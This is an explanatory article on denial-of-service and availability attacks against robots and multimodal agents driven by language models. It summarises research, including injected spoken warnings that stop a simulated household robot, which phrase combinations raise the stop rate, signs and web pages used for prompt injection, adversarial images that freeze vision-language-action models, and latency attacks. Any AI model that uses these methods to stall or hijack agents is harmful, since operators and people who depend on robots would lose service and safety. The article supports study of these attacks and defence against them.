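# Denial-of-Service and Availability Attacks on Robots and Multimodal AI Agents

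## What is an availability attack on a robot or a multimodal agent?

An availability attack keeps a system from doing its work in time, without making it do anything forbidden. An attacker can target a robot, or a software agent that works from what appears on a screen, through its ordinary inputs. A sound, a picture or a line of text can lead the AI model that controls the robot or agent to stop, wait, refuse the task, repeat the same steps or respond too late.

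*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse where a robot arm sorts packages. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, chooses the arm's actions based on camera pictures, a task description and a transcript of the microphone's audio. If a worker shouts that the arm must stop, the model stops it, as its designers intended. An attacker hides a five-dollar Bluetooth speaker behind a shelf and uses it to announce that a motor is overheating. Speech-recognition software transcribes the announcement, the model selects "stop", and the sorting ends, although nobody broke into the software and no part malfunctioned. Such attacks are awkward to deal with because stopping would have been the right response if the warning had been true. The paper's own experiments used a simulated home robot.

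### The third of three security aims

Computer security has three traditional aims. Confidentiality means only the people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means data and outputs are correct and nobody has tampered with them. Availability means the system works when its users need it. Someone who copies recordings from a household robot's camera violates confidentiality, and someone whose stickers cause a car to misread a stop sign violates integrity. The person with the hidden speaker attacks availability, because they want the robot to sit idle rather than to steal the warehouse's data or make the arm swing dangerously.

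The attacker's goal determines whether an attack is an availability attack. A false warning puts an untruth into the robot's transcript, which on its own is an integrity failure, but the untruth is meant to stop the work. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that perceive and act through a physical body, therefore records an attack's goal separately from its entry point.

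*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on adversarial input, which is input crafted to make a model fail, has dealt with integrity. This leaves a practical gap, because a slowed object detector may still label every pedestrian correctly, and an operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice the slowdown.

### How a language model chooses a robot's next action

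Many warehouse robots use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. In Steinberg and Gal's simulation, the model receives a picture of a room, the audio transcript, the conversation so far and the current instruction, such as fetching a bottle from the counter, at each decision point. It returns a short structured record with the name of one action, the details the action needs and a line of reasoning. There are 25 named actions. Some advance the task, such as navigating to a place or picking something up, but stopping, alerting a human and acknowledging a message do not. On a physical robot, conventional control software would turn the chosen name into motor commands. The camera would then take a new picture and the cycle would start again.

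Two features of this design matter for availability. First, "stop" and "acknowledge" are in the same list of actions as "pick up", so an attacker needs no special privilege to trigger them, and each turn used on one is lost to the task. Second, the transcript is plain text with no proof of who spoke, so a colleague's shout and a recording played through a loudspeaker look the same in it.

Liu and colleagues give a general form of the loop:

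(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, mₜ is the remembered and retrieved context at time t, and oₜ is the raw observation from the sensors. The system uses these to form a description of the world (sₜ), internal reasoning (hₜ), a plan (pₜ) and an executable action (aₜ). The action changes the state of the robot (r) and its surroundings (x), which the sensors then observe. Corruption at any point can spread to everything on its right and, through the next observation, back to the left. If a system writes out its plan, a separate program can inspect it before anything moves.

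### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually has no such checkpoint. It turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, and may never output its description of the world, its reasoning or its plan in a form an outsider could read.

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the models it attacks. The model receives the camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to do the task. It answers in tokens, the small units, usually fragments of words, that make up a language model's output. Designers of such VLAs divide the continuous range of each movement into steps and assign tokens to the steps, so predicting the next token amounts to choosing the next bit of motion. OpenVLA, an open-source model, produces each seven-dimensional movement one token at a time. Two other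 open models, SpatialVLA and π0, plan an action chunk, a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the model processes a new image.

A model that emits one token at a time usually signals completion with an end-of-sequence token. According to Wang and colleagues, SpatialVLA and π0 end an action chunk with this token, while OpenVLA has a special token that means "do nothing". An attacker can make the end-of-sequence token come immediately, which leaves the robot with no movement to carry out. Delaying or preventing the token instead makes the model generate extra tokens, each requiring more computation, until some limit cuts the output off.

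### Agents that work on a screen

A software agent that operates web pages or phone apps runs a loop much like the warehouse robot's. It takes a screenshot and sends it to a VLM, along with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The model selects an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling, ordinary software performs it, and a new screenshot shows the result. Some agents also retrieve documents or call other programs and add the results to the model's input. If the agent stalls, it can leave a form half filled or fail to make a booking.

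### Where an attacker can enter

The three loops share most of their entry points, though not equally.

| Entry point | Robot with an LLM or VLM planner | Robot with a VLA | Web or phone agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A played warning becomes transcript text | Relevant if speech supplies the instruction | Relevant if the agent accepts speech |
| Image | Altered pixels or a printed patch distort the scene | The same distortion acts on the movement tokens directly | A manipulated picture enters with the screenshot |
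| Written text | A sign or display in view reads like an order | The sign enters as part of the camera image | Text on the page or in a message reads like an order |
| Retrieved content | Documents, stored memories and tool results join the input | Little scope in a basic VLA, which takes only images and an instruction | Documents and tool results join the input |
| Training data | Poisoned examples plant a trigger for later use | Poisoned examples plant a trigger for later use | Poisoned examples plant a trigger for later use |

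Attacks that use images and attacks that use written text can be hard to tell apart, since both can reach the model through the camera. Liu and colleagues separate them by what goes wrong first. If an attacker alters pixels, the observation itself is false. With a planted sign, the camera works and the model reads the words correctly, but it wrongly treats them as having authority. The two attacks need different defenses, because a vision system that withstands every kind of visual noise will still read the sign. Planting text that a model then treats as an instruction is called prompt injection, and the text can also arrive through a retrieved document.

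Researchers have studied some kinds of attack much more than others. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues had collected by August 15, 2026, 29 involved corrupted sensor input and only 2 involved retrieved content or memory. These counts include attacks with any goal, not just availability attacks, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of danger.

Attackers can also disable a robot by cruder means. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor jamming and spoofing among the causes of system shutdowns. Steinberg and Gal concede that an attacker who can hide a speaker near a robot could also unplug it or block its path, which makes the hidden speaker much less alarming. This objection is weaker against the attack they consider most scalable, in which an attacker compromises a cloud transcription service and so reaches a whole fleet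 of robots at once.

### Five outcomes

Whatever the entry point, the damage to the task takes one of five forms.

- The agent halts. A planner selects "stop", or a VLA emits its end-of-sequence token before any movement.
- The agent waits, for instance after calling a human to look at a hazard that does not exist.
- The agent refuses, because the model or a safety filter around it classifies a legitimate task as a dangerous one.
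- The agent loops. In some of Steinberg and Gal's trials the model kept acknowledging the false warnings, even while stating that it would not act on them, and each acknowledgement displaced a step of the task.
- The agent answers late, because the input has caused far more computation than usual.

A denial-of-action attack makes an agent halt, wait or refuse, without necessarily adding to its computing load. A latency attack makes the model do more computation, so that it answers late or uses more energy. Gu and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason. An attack that traps an agent in a loop can be of either kind. A robot that says "noted" every few seconds computes no more per turn than a busy one, whereas an agent stuck calling other programs repeatedly costs more money with every call.

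### Why doing nothing can do harm

Stopping is the safest available response for many machines, and engineers design for it. A sorting arm that stops endangers nobody, and only money and time are lost. Stopping may no longer be the safest response when the surroundings keep moving or when someone depends on the task being finished.

Robots can also become unavailable in real traffic without an attacker. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 driverless taxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan in spring 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

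A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect on the cars of the American operator Waymo. The company had programmed them to treat a dead traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many froze instead, and the remote staff who normally help stuck cars could not keep up with the requests. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian retelling of an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and one stationary car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures are secondhand and deserve some caution. In both episodes, a stationary vehicle became a hazard or an obstacle to people who were not riding in it.

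Wang and colleagues warn that freezing a robot could interrupt a surgical procedure, disrupt a production line, or cause a collision after a sudden stop. These are projections, since they ran all their experiments in simulation. They also give a plausible reason why a freeze might last. A motionless robot looks like one that is on standby or has finished, so people nearby may not realize they need to step in.

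A late response can have the same effect as no response. Gu and colleagues note that a car that detects a pedestrian one second late may be too late to act, depending on how far ahead it plans and what it does in the meantime.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Studies of these attacks differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can calculate how a small change to an image would shift the output. A black-box attacker has no such access, but might supply inputs and observe the results, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it carries over. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box category for attackers who know part of the system, such as its architecture.

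The two attacks described so far are near opposite ends of the range of attacker knowledge and access. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the VLA fully and can alter the camera image, but doesn't know what instruction the user will give. Steinberg and Gal assume no knowledge of the model, only a way to get a few ordinary words into the transcript. White-box access is plausible when a robot runs an open-source model, because anyone can download the parameters. But to alter what the model sees, an attacker also needs access to the scene or the data stream. A study can be realistic about one of these requirements and assume too much about the other.

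The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack produces the outcome that the study counts as success. That outcome differs between studies. Steinberg and Gal count trials in which the model stops the robot, whereas Wang and colleagues count altered images that cause a consistent state of paralysis, so equal ASRs in the two studies would not mean that the attacks were equally dangerous.

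A narrow definition, such as one that counts only outright stops, can also miss most of the disruption. In one of Steinberg and Gal's conditions, a model told to distrust audio stopped outright in 10 percent of attacked trials, but it stopped, raised a false alert or merely acknowledged the warning in 98 percent. That higher rate has to be compared with the rate in trials without an attack, which was only 31.5 percentage points lower.

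## How do these attacks differ from classic denial of service?

Classic denial of service usually overwhelms a computer with traffic. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006), a guide for network engineers, defines it more broadly as an attempt by one or more machines to prevent a victim from doing useful work. Many of its examples involve using up a finite resource, such as network link capacity, processor time or the memory a server uses to track its connections.

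The SYN flood is a well-known denial-of-service attack. To connect to a server, a computer first sends a short request. The server sets aside some memory, replies and waits for a confirmation. An attacker sends many requests and confirms none, so half-open connections fill the memory faster than the server discards them, and legitimate users can't connect. If one machine can't send enough traffic, the attacker can take over other people's computers and send requests from them too, which makes it a distributed denial-of-service attack.

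Operators defend themselves with spare capacity, limits on requests per sender, and filters that drop suspicious traffic. The filters can't be perfect, because a sudden crowd of real visitors can look just like a subtle attack. But operators can at least see that traffic has risen.

### Small inputs that cause a lot of work

Algorithmic-complexity attacks need much less traffic because they exploit the way software processes its input. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) demonstrated this on hash tables, which programs use to store items and find them again quickly. A hash function assigns each item to one of many buckets. If the items spread out evenly, adding another takes about the same time however many are already stored. But if an attacker chooses items that all land in the same bucket, the program may have to compare each new item with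 every earlier one. Adding n items then takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 items.

Crosby and Wallach computed roughly 100,000 colliding strings, about 2.5 megabytes of text, for each of two versions of the programming language Perl, which had different hash functions. Perl took 2 seconds to load the strings meant for the other version and almost two hours to load those meant for the version in use. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes Bro was dropping as much as 71 percent of its traffic. Triggering a program's worst case does not guarantee an outage, however. The effect was much weaker on Squid, which stores copies of web pages and took 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to load about 143,000 addresses.

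These attacks still need many colliding items, but an attacker can send them all in one message. An advisory on the Full Disclosure mailing list warned in December 2011 that a single web request could use up hours of processor time this way. The CERT Coordination Center's *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011) attributed the problem to programming languages that did not randomize their hash functions enough or limit collisions.

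Regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text, have a similar weakness. Some patterns contain one repetition inside another, and many matching programs try every way of dividing the text between the two before reporting that there is no match. There are more than 500 million ways to divide a run of 30 identical letters into consecutive groups, and each extra letter doubles the number. A short line of text can therefore keep a processor busy for a very long time.

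### Latency attacks belong to the same family

Gu and colleagues describe latency attacks as algorithmic-complexity attacks on neural networks whose computation varies with the input. In translation software, for example, an attacker can make the model do more work by delaying its end-of-sequence token. They report that an attack called NMTSloth increased processing time on ordinary processors by between 85 and 3,153 percent across three translation systems by changing a single character or token. The altered sentence was about as long as the original, so a limit on the number or size of requests would not have blocked it.

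Latency attacks on models are only partly comparable to attacks on hash tables. Crosby and Wallach could calculate the worst case because they knew the algorithm, whereas most studies of latency attacks search for inputs that slow the model down without establishing a true maximum, as Gu and colleagues point out. The defenses also differ. Randomizing a hash function stops attackers from predicting collisions, and users notice nothing. But the length of a model's answer has to depend on the question, and some legitimate questions need long answers, so it's hard to stop attackers from forcing long answers without affecting other users.

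Security catalogues already include latency attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists them as "energy-latency" attacks, one of eleven major types of attack on AI. It matches this type to entries in two American catalogues, one from the standards agency NIST and the other a database of attack techniques called MITRE ATLAS. None of the eleven types specifically covers making an agent stop. The guide sorts attacks by technique, so a halt caused by planted text would presumably count as prompt injection, and a halt caused by altered pixels as evasion, its term for input crafted to make a model err.

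### Stopping an agent without exhausting anything

In a denial-of-action attack, the agent can have all the computing power it needs. A planner that reads a false warning can select "stop" in a response of ordinary length. A VLA that emits its end-of-sequence token immediately, as in Wang and colleagues' attack, probably does less computation than usual.

Older attacks on computer networks can work this way too. Handley and Rescorla give the example of services that lock an account after a few failed passwords. An attacker who knows someone's username can enter wrong passwords on purpose and lock the owner out. Some intrusion detectors automatically block any computer that seems hostile, so an attacker can forge messages that appear to come from an innocent computer and get it blocked. In both examples, the protective mechanism works as designed but acts on false evidence.

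A robot that stops at a false alarm resembles the locked account, but the lockout follows a fixed rule that an engineer can read and change, for instance by allowing ten attempts instead of three. Whether a language model stops a robot depends on how the model interprets a phrase in context, which is much harder to predict.

The table compares typical cases. Here "classic" means a flood of traffic.

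| Kind of attack | What is used up | How many inputs | What a network monitor sees | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic denial of service | Bandwidth, connection memory or processor time | Many, often from many machines | A surge of traffic | The flood stops or filters block it |
| Algorithmic-complexity attack | Mostly processor time | One request packed with chosen data, or a slow stream | Little unusual traffic | The computation finishes or reaches a limit; a software fix prevents a repeat |
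| Latency attack on a neural network | Model computation, energy or time | Sometimes one; a camera-based attack may need to affect many frames | Ordinary requests, or nothing if the input arrives through a sensor | The attacker's input disappears, or a limit cuts the computation short |
| Denial of action | No computing resource; the agent loses working time | One or a few, repeated to prolong the disruption | Ordinary messages, or nothing if the input is a sound or a sign | The attacker's input disappears and the agent resumes, perhaps after a person restarts it |

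The last column leaves out attacks planted in a model's training data or parameters. Gu and colleagues explain that these can persist from one input to the next, and removing them may require expensive retraining. The effects of an attack through ordinary input can also outlast that input. A robot that waits for a human to restart it stays idle after the false warning ends, just as a locked account stays locked after the attacker leaves.

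### What to call a triggered halt

In April 2026 Steinberg and Gal named their attack "semantic denial of service". They argue that it exhausts a different kind of resource, the robot's "willingness to continue acting". The exhaustion is metaphorical, since nothing runs out and the model can return to the task on its next turn. But the name still fits, because the operator loses the robot's services whatever the processor is doing.

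Gu and colleagues disagreed in September 2026. They class the spoken-warning attack and Wang and colleagues' robot-freezing attack as "availability-adjacent", because neither study showed that the model did more computation. They reserve the term "latency attack" for studies that measure or deliberately increase computation, response time, energy use or missed deadlines. Only one of the attacks on embodied agents that they reviewed qualified. It planted a hidden trigger in a driving model, which then produced abnormally long responses whenever a certain kind of reflection appeared in the camera image.

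Their narrower definition helps engineers choose a defense. If an attack increases computation, engineers can measure its amplification factor and limit the computation. The amplification factor is the computation used under attack divided by the computation used for a comparable harmless input. Limiting output length does nothing against an attack that makes a model output "stop" in its usual number of tokens. Combining statistics for the two kinds of attack would make such limits look either more or less effective than they are.

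Steinberg and Gal's definition suits an operator who wants to know how much work the robots failed to do. It covers false alerts and endless acknowledgements, which monitoring computing load could easily miss. It also leads the operator to look at where a warning came from and whether anyone checked it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gu and colleagues adopt NIST's definition of availability attacks, which includes any attempt to make a system less useful or less able to provide its service. A triggered halt fits both that definition and Handley and Rescorla's definition of denial of service. "Availability-adjacent" is therefore a confusing label, and it would be clearer to call a triggered halt an availability attack but not a latency attack. An attack could be both if a false warning made a model reason for much longer before it stopped the robot.

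### Three borderline cases

Unplugging a robot is denial of service by Handley and Rescorla's account, which includes cutting cables and switching a system off. The robot stops, but not because of its model's output or a deceptive input. The operator needs a locked door or a backup battery rather than a better model or a secure microphone, so it makes sense to treat unplugging as physical sabotage, separate from denial of action.

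Blocking the robot's path is harder to classify. The robot's camera may detect the obstacle and its planner may correctly choose to wait, so the attacker has stopped the robot through its own decision. But the obstacle is real. The robot should also wait if a warehouse worker left the same box there by accident, and getting better at recognizing deception would not get it moving. A useful distinction is whether the agent stops because of something false. For example, if a picture of a box made the robot wait in front of an empty aisle, better perception could solve the problem.

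An attack can also make a robot act wrongly until its task fails. Gu and colleagues describe an attack in which a patch in the camera's view disrupts the link between the instruction and the image, so that the robot repeats incorrect movements. They class it as an integrity attack because the demonstrated effect is wrong action, although it would be an availability attack if classified only by the attacker's goal, which may be just to make the task fail. Their choice is more practical because stopping a robot that is making wrong movements may limit the damage, whereas a denial-of-action attack does its damage by stopping the robot.

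### Why not simply unplug the robot?

The objection, which Steinberg and Gal concede, is largely right if the target is one robot in a room the attacker can enter, because a cardboard box might stop the robot as well as a hidden speaker would. It is less convincing when the attacker wants to stop many robots or can't get near them.

An attacker who unplugs machines has to visit each one, but a false announcement over a public-address system could reach every listening robot in a building. Steinberg and Gal include public-address systems and telephones among the possible routes. To reach a whole fleet through its cloud transcription service, an attacker would first have to break into that service, which is much harder than hiding a five-dollar speaker. Steinberg and Gal call the attack cheap and scalable, but extending it from the robots within earshot to a whole fleet would probably be expensive.

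An intruder who controlled the transcription service could also shut it down, but that might achieve less. Robots that can work without speech could carry on, whereas a false warning might stop them. These scenarios are hypothetical. In their experiments, Steinberg and Gal put the warnings directly into the simulated robot's transcript and did not test a loudspeaker, a telephone or a compromised service.

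The objection is weak for software agents. Someone who wants to stall another person's web agent usually can't reach the computer it runs on, but can publish a page that the agent might read. Gu and colleagues note that attackers who plant content this way don't need to contact the target system directly. However, they may have no control over whether the system finds and uses the content.

In principle, these attacks are also easier to hide than a physical obstruction. Anyone walking past can see a loose plug or a box in the aisle, but a hidden speaker may take longer to find, and people can't hear an ultrasonic one. Steinberg and Gal cite two earlier attacks, DolphinAttack and SurfingAttack, which sent inaudible commands to voice assistants with success rates above 95 percent in controlled environments. A moving robot in a noisy warehouse could be harder to attack. Steinberg and Gal also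 claim that a robot stuck acknowledging warnings would not set off anomaly detection, but they did not test this against a detector. An operator who keeps the transcripts would have a written record of every false warning.

Gu and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to cause physical harm may spend a great deal to delay a single action by a single vehicle. False warnings can also cause damage that unplugging a machine cannot. Steinberg and Gal expect that staff who receive too many will learn to ignore alerts, including real ones.

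## Why does a spoken safety warning stop a robot?

Steinberg and Gal attribute the effect to training. Language models learn to associate warnings with stopping, both from their initial training text and from later training to follow instructions. When speech-recognition software passes on a remark about an overheating motor, the model has no temperature reading to check it against and cannot identify the speaker, so stopping can seem sensible.

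A false warning usually doesn't stop the robot, though. With no special defenses, the four models that Steinberg and Gal tested stopped it in 9.6 to 40.4 percent of trials with a false warning, depending on the model, and in under 0.5 percent of trials without one. The much higher figures in the same study, up to 98.3 percent, come from trials with the most effective phrases, often several at once.

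### A household robot made of text and pictures

The attacker can only add a phrase of one to five tokens to the robot's transcript. Unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker isn't trying to get the model to break its rules. The phrases are ordinary commands and warnings, and Steinberg and Gal did not tune them to any particular model.

Steinberg and Gal based the robot's instructions on a published prompt for the Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The instructions describe a home assistant that tidies, fetches things, monitors the house and keeps the family safe. Google's Imagen 4 generated photorealistic views of a home from about half a meter above the floor. Twenty scenes, in settings from kitchens to stairs, include people. Another 15 are for tests with several phrases at once; some are normal, some hazardous and some ambiguous. The 25 named actions range from watering plants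 to stopping all activity, and a catch-all function covers anything else.

The four VLMs were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3.5-38B. Anyone can download the last two. Steinberg and Gal delivered the phrases in three ways. The first two placed them in the robot's audio log, with the speaker labeled as unknown in one and as the verified operator in the other. The third put the same words in the operator's typed message.

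Eight of the 15 phrases tell the robot to stop (five in English and three in Chinese). The other seven report a danger, such as smoke or a child at risk, without telling the robot what to do.

The household role may make the attack easier because it includes a duty to keep people safe and a notice that speech in the room will arrive as messages. A robot whose instructions mention only sorting parcels might react differently to the same warning.

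### Three ways to lose a turn

Besides hard stops, which are all that their ASR counts, Steinberg and Gal's disruption success rate (DSR) includes two less obvious responses:

DSR = (hard stops + false alerts + acknowledgements) / trials

In a false alert, the model calls a human to deal with a danger that doesn't exist. In an acknowledgement, it only replies that it received the warning. Steinberg and Gal call a series of acknowledgements an acknowledge loop, in which the robot loses working time in proportion to how often the attacker speaks.

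The two measures can rank the same phrase very differently. A reported gas leak stopped the robot in only 5.0 percent of trials on average, which puts it eleventh among the 15 phrases. But it had the highest DSR, 59.0 percent, because the models usually responded in some other disruptive way.

DSR counts a short acknowledgement and a complete stop equally, although a robot might recover from the first in seconds and need a person to restart it after the second. A DSR of 59 percent therefore doesn't mean the robot loses 59 percent of its working time. A trial with only one decision also can't show a loop, though it can show an acknowledgement.

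Models sometimes waste turns even when nobody attacks them, so Steinberg and Gal also calculate a net DSR by subtracting the rate in trials without an injected phrase. Their figures for this background rate are hard to reconcile. They report that Qwen3-VL acknowledged something in 5 to 25 percent of unattacked trials, depending on its instructions. But when the model was told to distrust audio, the difference between its DSR and net DSR implies a background rate of 66.5 percent. Stops or false alerts would have to account for the other 40 points or so.

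Acknowledgements may also be hard for automatic safeguards to catch. Liu and colleagues classify the spoken-warning attack as an attack on a robot's execution and availability, an area where they found few direct attacks but many defenses. They warn that a monitor that checks one action at a time can miss risks that build up over time. A single acknowledgement is harmless, so such a monitor would have nothing to flag.

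### Commands work better than descriptions of danger

Steinberg and Gal's breakdown by phrase covers one of the audio routes and pools results from all seven sets of instructions they tried, six of which include a defense. The rates are therefore lower than they would be for an undefended robot, but we can still compare the phrases with each other.

The word "stop" alone halted the robot in 16.1 percent of trials, averaged over the four models. Adding "immediately" raised this to 30.9 percent, and a full sentence saying that the robot must stop immediately raised it to 44.1 percent. The full sentence names the robot, which may make it clearer that the order is meant for the robot and not for someone else in the room. An exclamation of alarm followed by "stop" averaged 11.3 percent, less than "stop" alone, although Gemini responded to it more often.

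Reports of danger caused far fewer stops but still disrupted many trials.

| Reported danger | Hard stops (%) | Any disruption, DSR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating motor | 15.7 | 52.1 |
| Smoke | 5.8 | 48.6 |
| Gas leak | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| Hand caught in the mechanism | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Chemical spill | 3.2 | 23.6 |
| Child in danger | 2.6 | 27.7 |
| Structural crack | 1.5 | 38.6 |

Steinberg and Gal argue that a warning is more effective if the camera can't disprove it. A camera image can show that a reported spill isn't there, but it reveals little about the temperature inside the robot's motor. They support this with stop rates of 10.9 percent for the overheating motor and 2.4 percent for the spill. Their comparison evidently pools the trials differently from the table.

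This explanation fits the other dangers less well if only stops are counted. A camera can't see a gas leak but can often see smoke, yet the gas warning caused slightly fewer stops than the smoke warning. The explanation fits DSR better, since the two invisible dangers, gas and motor heat, rank first and second. Perhaps the models do respond more strongly to warnings they can't check, but respond to gas by calling a human rather than stopping. The seven phrases differ in too many other ways to settle this. A better test would keep the warning the same and vary whether the picture contradicts it.

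### The same order in Chinese

Three of the stop commands are in Chinese and have close English equivalents, which allows a rough comparison between languages. Qwen3-VL stopped more often for the Chinese version of all three commands. The largest gap was for the order to stop immediately, where it stopped 68.6 percent of the time in Chinese and 39.1 percent in English. Gemini and GPT-5-Nano stopped less often for the Chinese version of all three. InternVL, although it also comes from China, stopped more often for the Chinese version of only one.

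A defense tuned on English phrases might therefore miss the ones that work best on a particular model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a robot uses also can't be sure which language will work.

### Why the audio log has more influence than the operator

A phrase in the audio log stopped the robot in 8.1 to 14.1 percent of trials, but the same words in the operator's typed message stopped it in only 2.2 to 4.4 percent. The robot is supposed to obey the operator, so a model that simply followed instructions might have stopped more often for the typed message.

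Steinberg and Gal's explanation is that the audio label makes the phrase look like a sensor reading. A model may treat words from a sensor as evidence about the room, but treat the same words in a typed message as a stray fragment of a request. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the label from the oddness of a warning in the middle of a typed request for a bottle. In either case, the experiment shows that developers can change how a robot responds to speech by changing how they present the transcript to the model.

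### Different warnings together

In another experiment, Steinberg and Gal put one, two or three phrases into the transcript at the same decision point. They chose from the six most effective phrases and either repeated one or combined different ones. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stopped.

| Phrases in the transcript | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | InternVL3.5 (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) | GPT-5-Nano (%) |
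|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 74.2 | 38.3 | 70.0 | 64.6 |
| The same phrase twice | 75.0 | 35.8 | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Two different phrases | 77.5 | 65.8 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| The same phrase three times | 80.0 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 59.4 |
| Three different phrases | 98.3 | 79.2 | 90.0 | 95.6 |

Using different warning phrases stopped every model more often than repeating the same one. Repetition often made the attack less effective. Qwen3-VL, for example, stopped far less often when a phrase appeared two or three times than when it appeared once.

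The results for the strongest phrases don't support Steinberg and Gal's general claims about how much varying the phrases helps. They say in one place that varied phrases are two to four times as effective as repeated ones, and in another that they are two to eight times as effective. The ratios in the table run from about 1.0, for Gemini with two phrases, to 2.7, for InternVL with three. Weaker phrases could produce larger ratios, since a repeated report of danger stopped the robot in only 2.8 percent of trials.

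The paper also claims that adding a second, different phrase works better than repeating the first phrase a third time. This is true for three models but not for Gemini, which stopped in 77.5 percent of trials with two different phrases and in 80.0 percent with one phrase repeated three times.

The 98.3 percent peak needs a similar correction. Gemini reached that stop rate when given three different strong phrases at a single decision point. Elsewhere in the paper, Steinberg and Gal attribute it to their tests of longer conversations, where the highest stop rate was 87.0 percent. In their survey, Gu and colleagues cite 98.3 percent as the highest rate that short phrases achieved, without mentioning that it took three of them. Someone reading only the survey could easily think that one short warning stops a robot almost every time.

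### Do the models treat two warnings as corroboration?

Steinberg and Gal propose that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence. A single "stop" might be noise, but a "stop" along with a report of an overheating motor looks like two separate sources describing the same emergency. Engineers want safety systems to behave this way, and Steinberg and Gal cite international standards for industrial robots and electronic safety systems that call for it. In the attack, though, both warnings come from the same person, and the transcript doesn't show this.

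They offer this as a hypothesis, and their first evidence comes from the explanations the models wrote when they stopped the robot. The models cited at least two kinds of signal in 63.0 percent of explanations when the two phrases were different and in 46.1 percent when a phrase was repeated. In most of the repeated-phrase explanations that cited at least two kinds, the second signal was something in the picture. The models focused on the repetition itself in 45.1 percent of explanations for repeated phrases and 7.5 percent for different ones.

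These explanations are not very reliable, for several reasons. The required answer format puts the action before the explanation. Since a language model writes its output in order, the explanation can't have influenced the choice of action, although some models also do hidden reasoning before they answer. The analysis also covers only trials in which the robot stopped, so it can't show whether mentioning two signals makes a stop more likely. And some explanations cite repetition as a sign of urgency, but three of the four models stopped less often when the phrase appeared three times.

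The second piece of evidence is stronger because it concerns behavior. Steinberg and Gal found that a stop command paired with a report of danger stopped the robot in 31.3 percent of trials, compared with 28.0 percent for two stop commands. With three phrases, the gap was wider, at 45.3 percent compared with 37.6 percent. If adding a phrase helped only by giving the attacker another chance to hit on words the model is sensitive to, two stop commands should have done at least as well as the mixed pair, because a stop command alone worked in 19.5 percent of trials and a report of danger alone in 5.2 percent.

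A simple calculation also supports their view. If each phrase stopped the robot independently, a mixed pair would succeed in 1 − (0.948 × 0.805), or about 24 percent of trials, and a pair of stop commands in 1 − 0.805², or about 35 percent. Mixed pairs succeeded more often than this and pairs of commands less often, as one would expect if the models treated two commands as near-duplicates but a danger as new information alongside a command. The calculation is rough, because the models differ greatly in sensitivity and the single phrases may not have been tested under the same conditions as the pairs.

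Steinberg and Gal overstate the benefit of combining a report of danger with a stop command. They say reports of danger gain about three times as much from this mixed pairing as stop commands gain from being paired with each other, but most of that gain comes from the stop command, which is effective by itself. Adding a report of danger to a stop command gains 11.8 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for adding a second stop command. The difference in their data is modest and doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a stop command may seem more reasonable when the transcript also contains a reason for it. Steinberg and Gal accept that confirming the mechanism would require looking at what happens inside the models.

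### Longer conversations

A robot at work makes many decisions in a row, so Steinberg and Gal also ran four-turn conversations. At every turn the model saw the scene and its own earlier answers, and some turns included the attacker's phrase. One might expect a model to get used to false warnings and start ignoring them.

Steinberg and Gal report the opposite. Without special defenses, Qwen3-VL stopped the robot in 87.0 percent of the attacked turns, compared with 28.2 percent in single-decision trials. InternVL's rate rose from 17.6 to 78.2 percent. Steinberg and Gal suggest that once a model has written about safety in one answer, it is more likely to stop the robot in the next.

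The choice of phrases could explain much of this increase. The 28.2 percent for Qwen3-VL is an average that includes weak phrases. With only the five strongest phrases and the same undefended instructions, the model stopped in 84.0 percent of single-decision trials, close to its rate in conversation. The next table compares those single-decision rates with the rates in conversation for all four models.

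| Model | One decision, five strongest phrases: stops (%) | One decision, five strongest phrases: DSR (%) | Conversation: stops (%) | Conversation: DSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0 | 77.0 | 63.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4 | 70.4 | 24.2 | 45.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 78.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0 | 96.0 | 87.0 | 99.5 |

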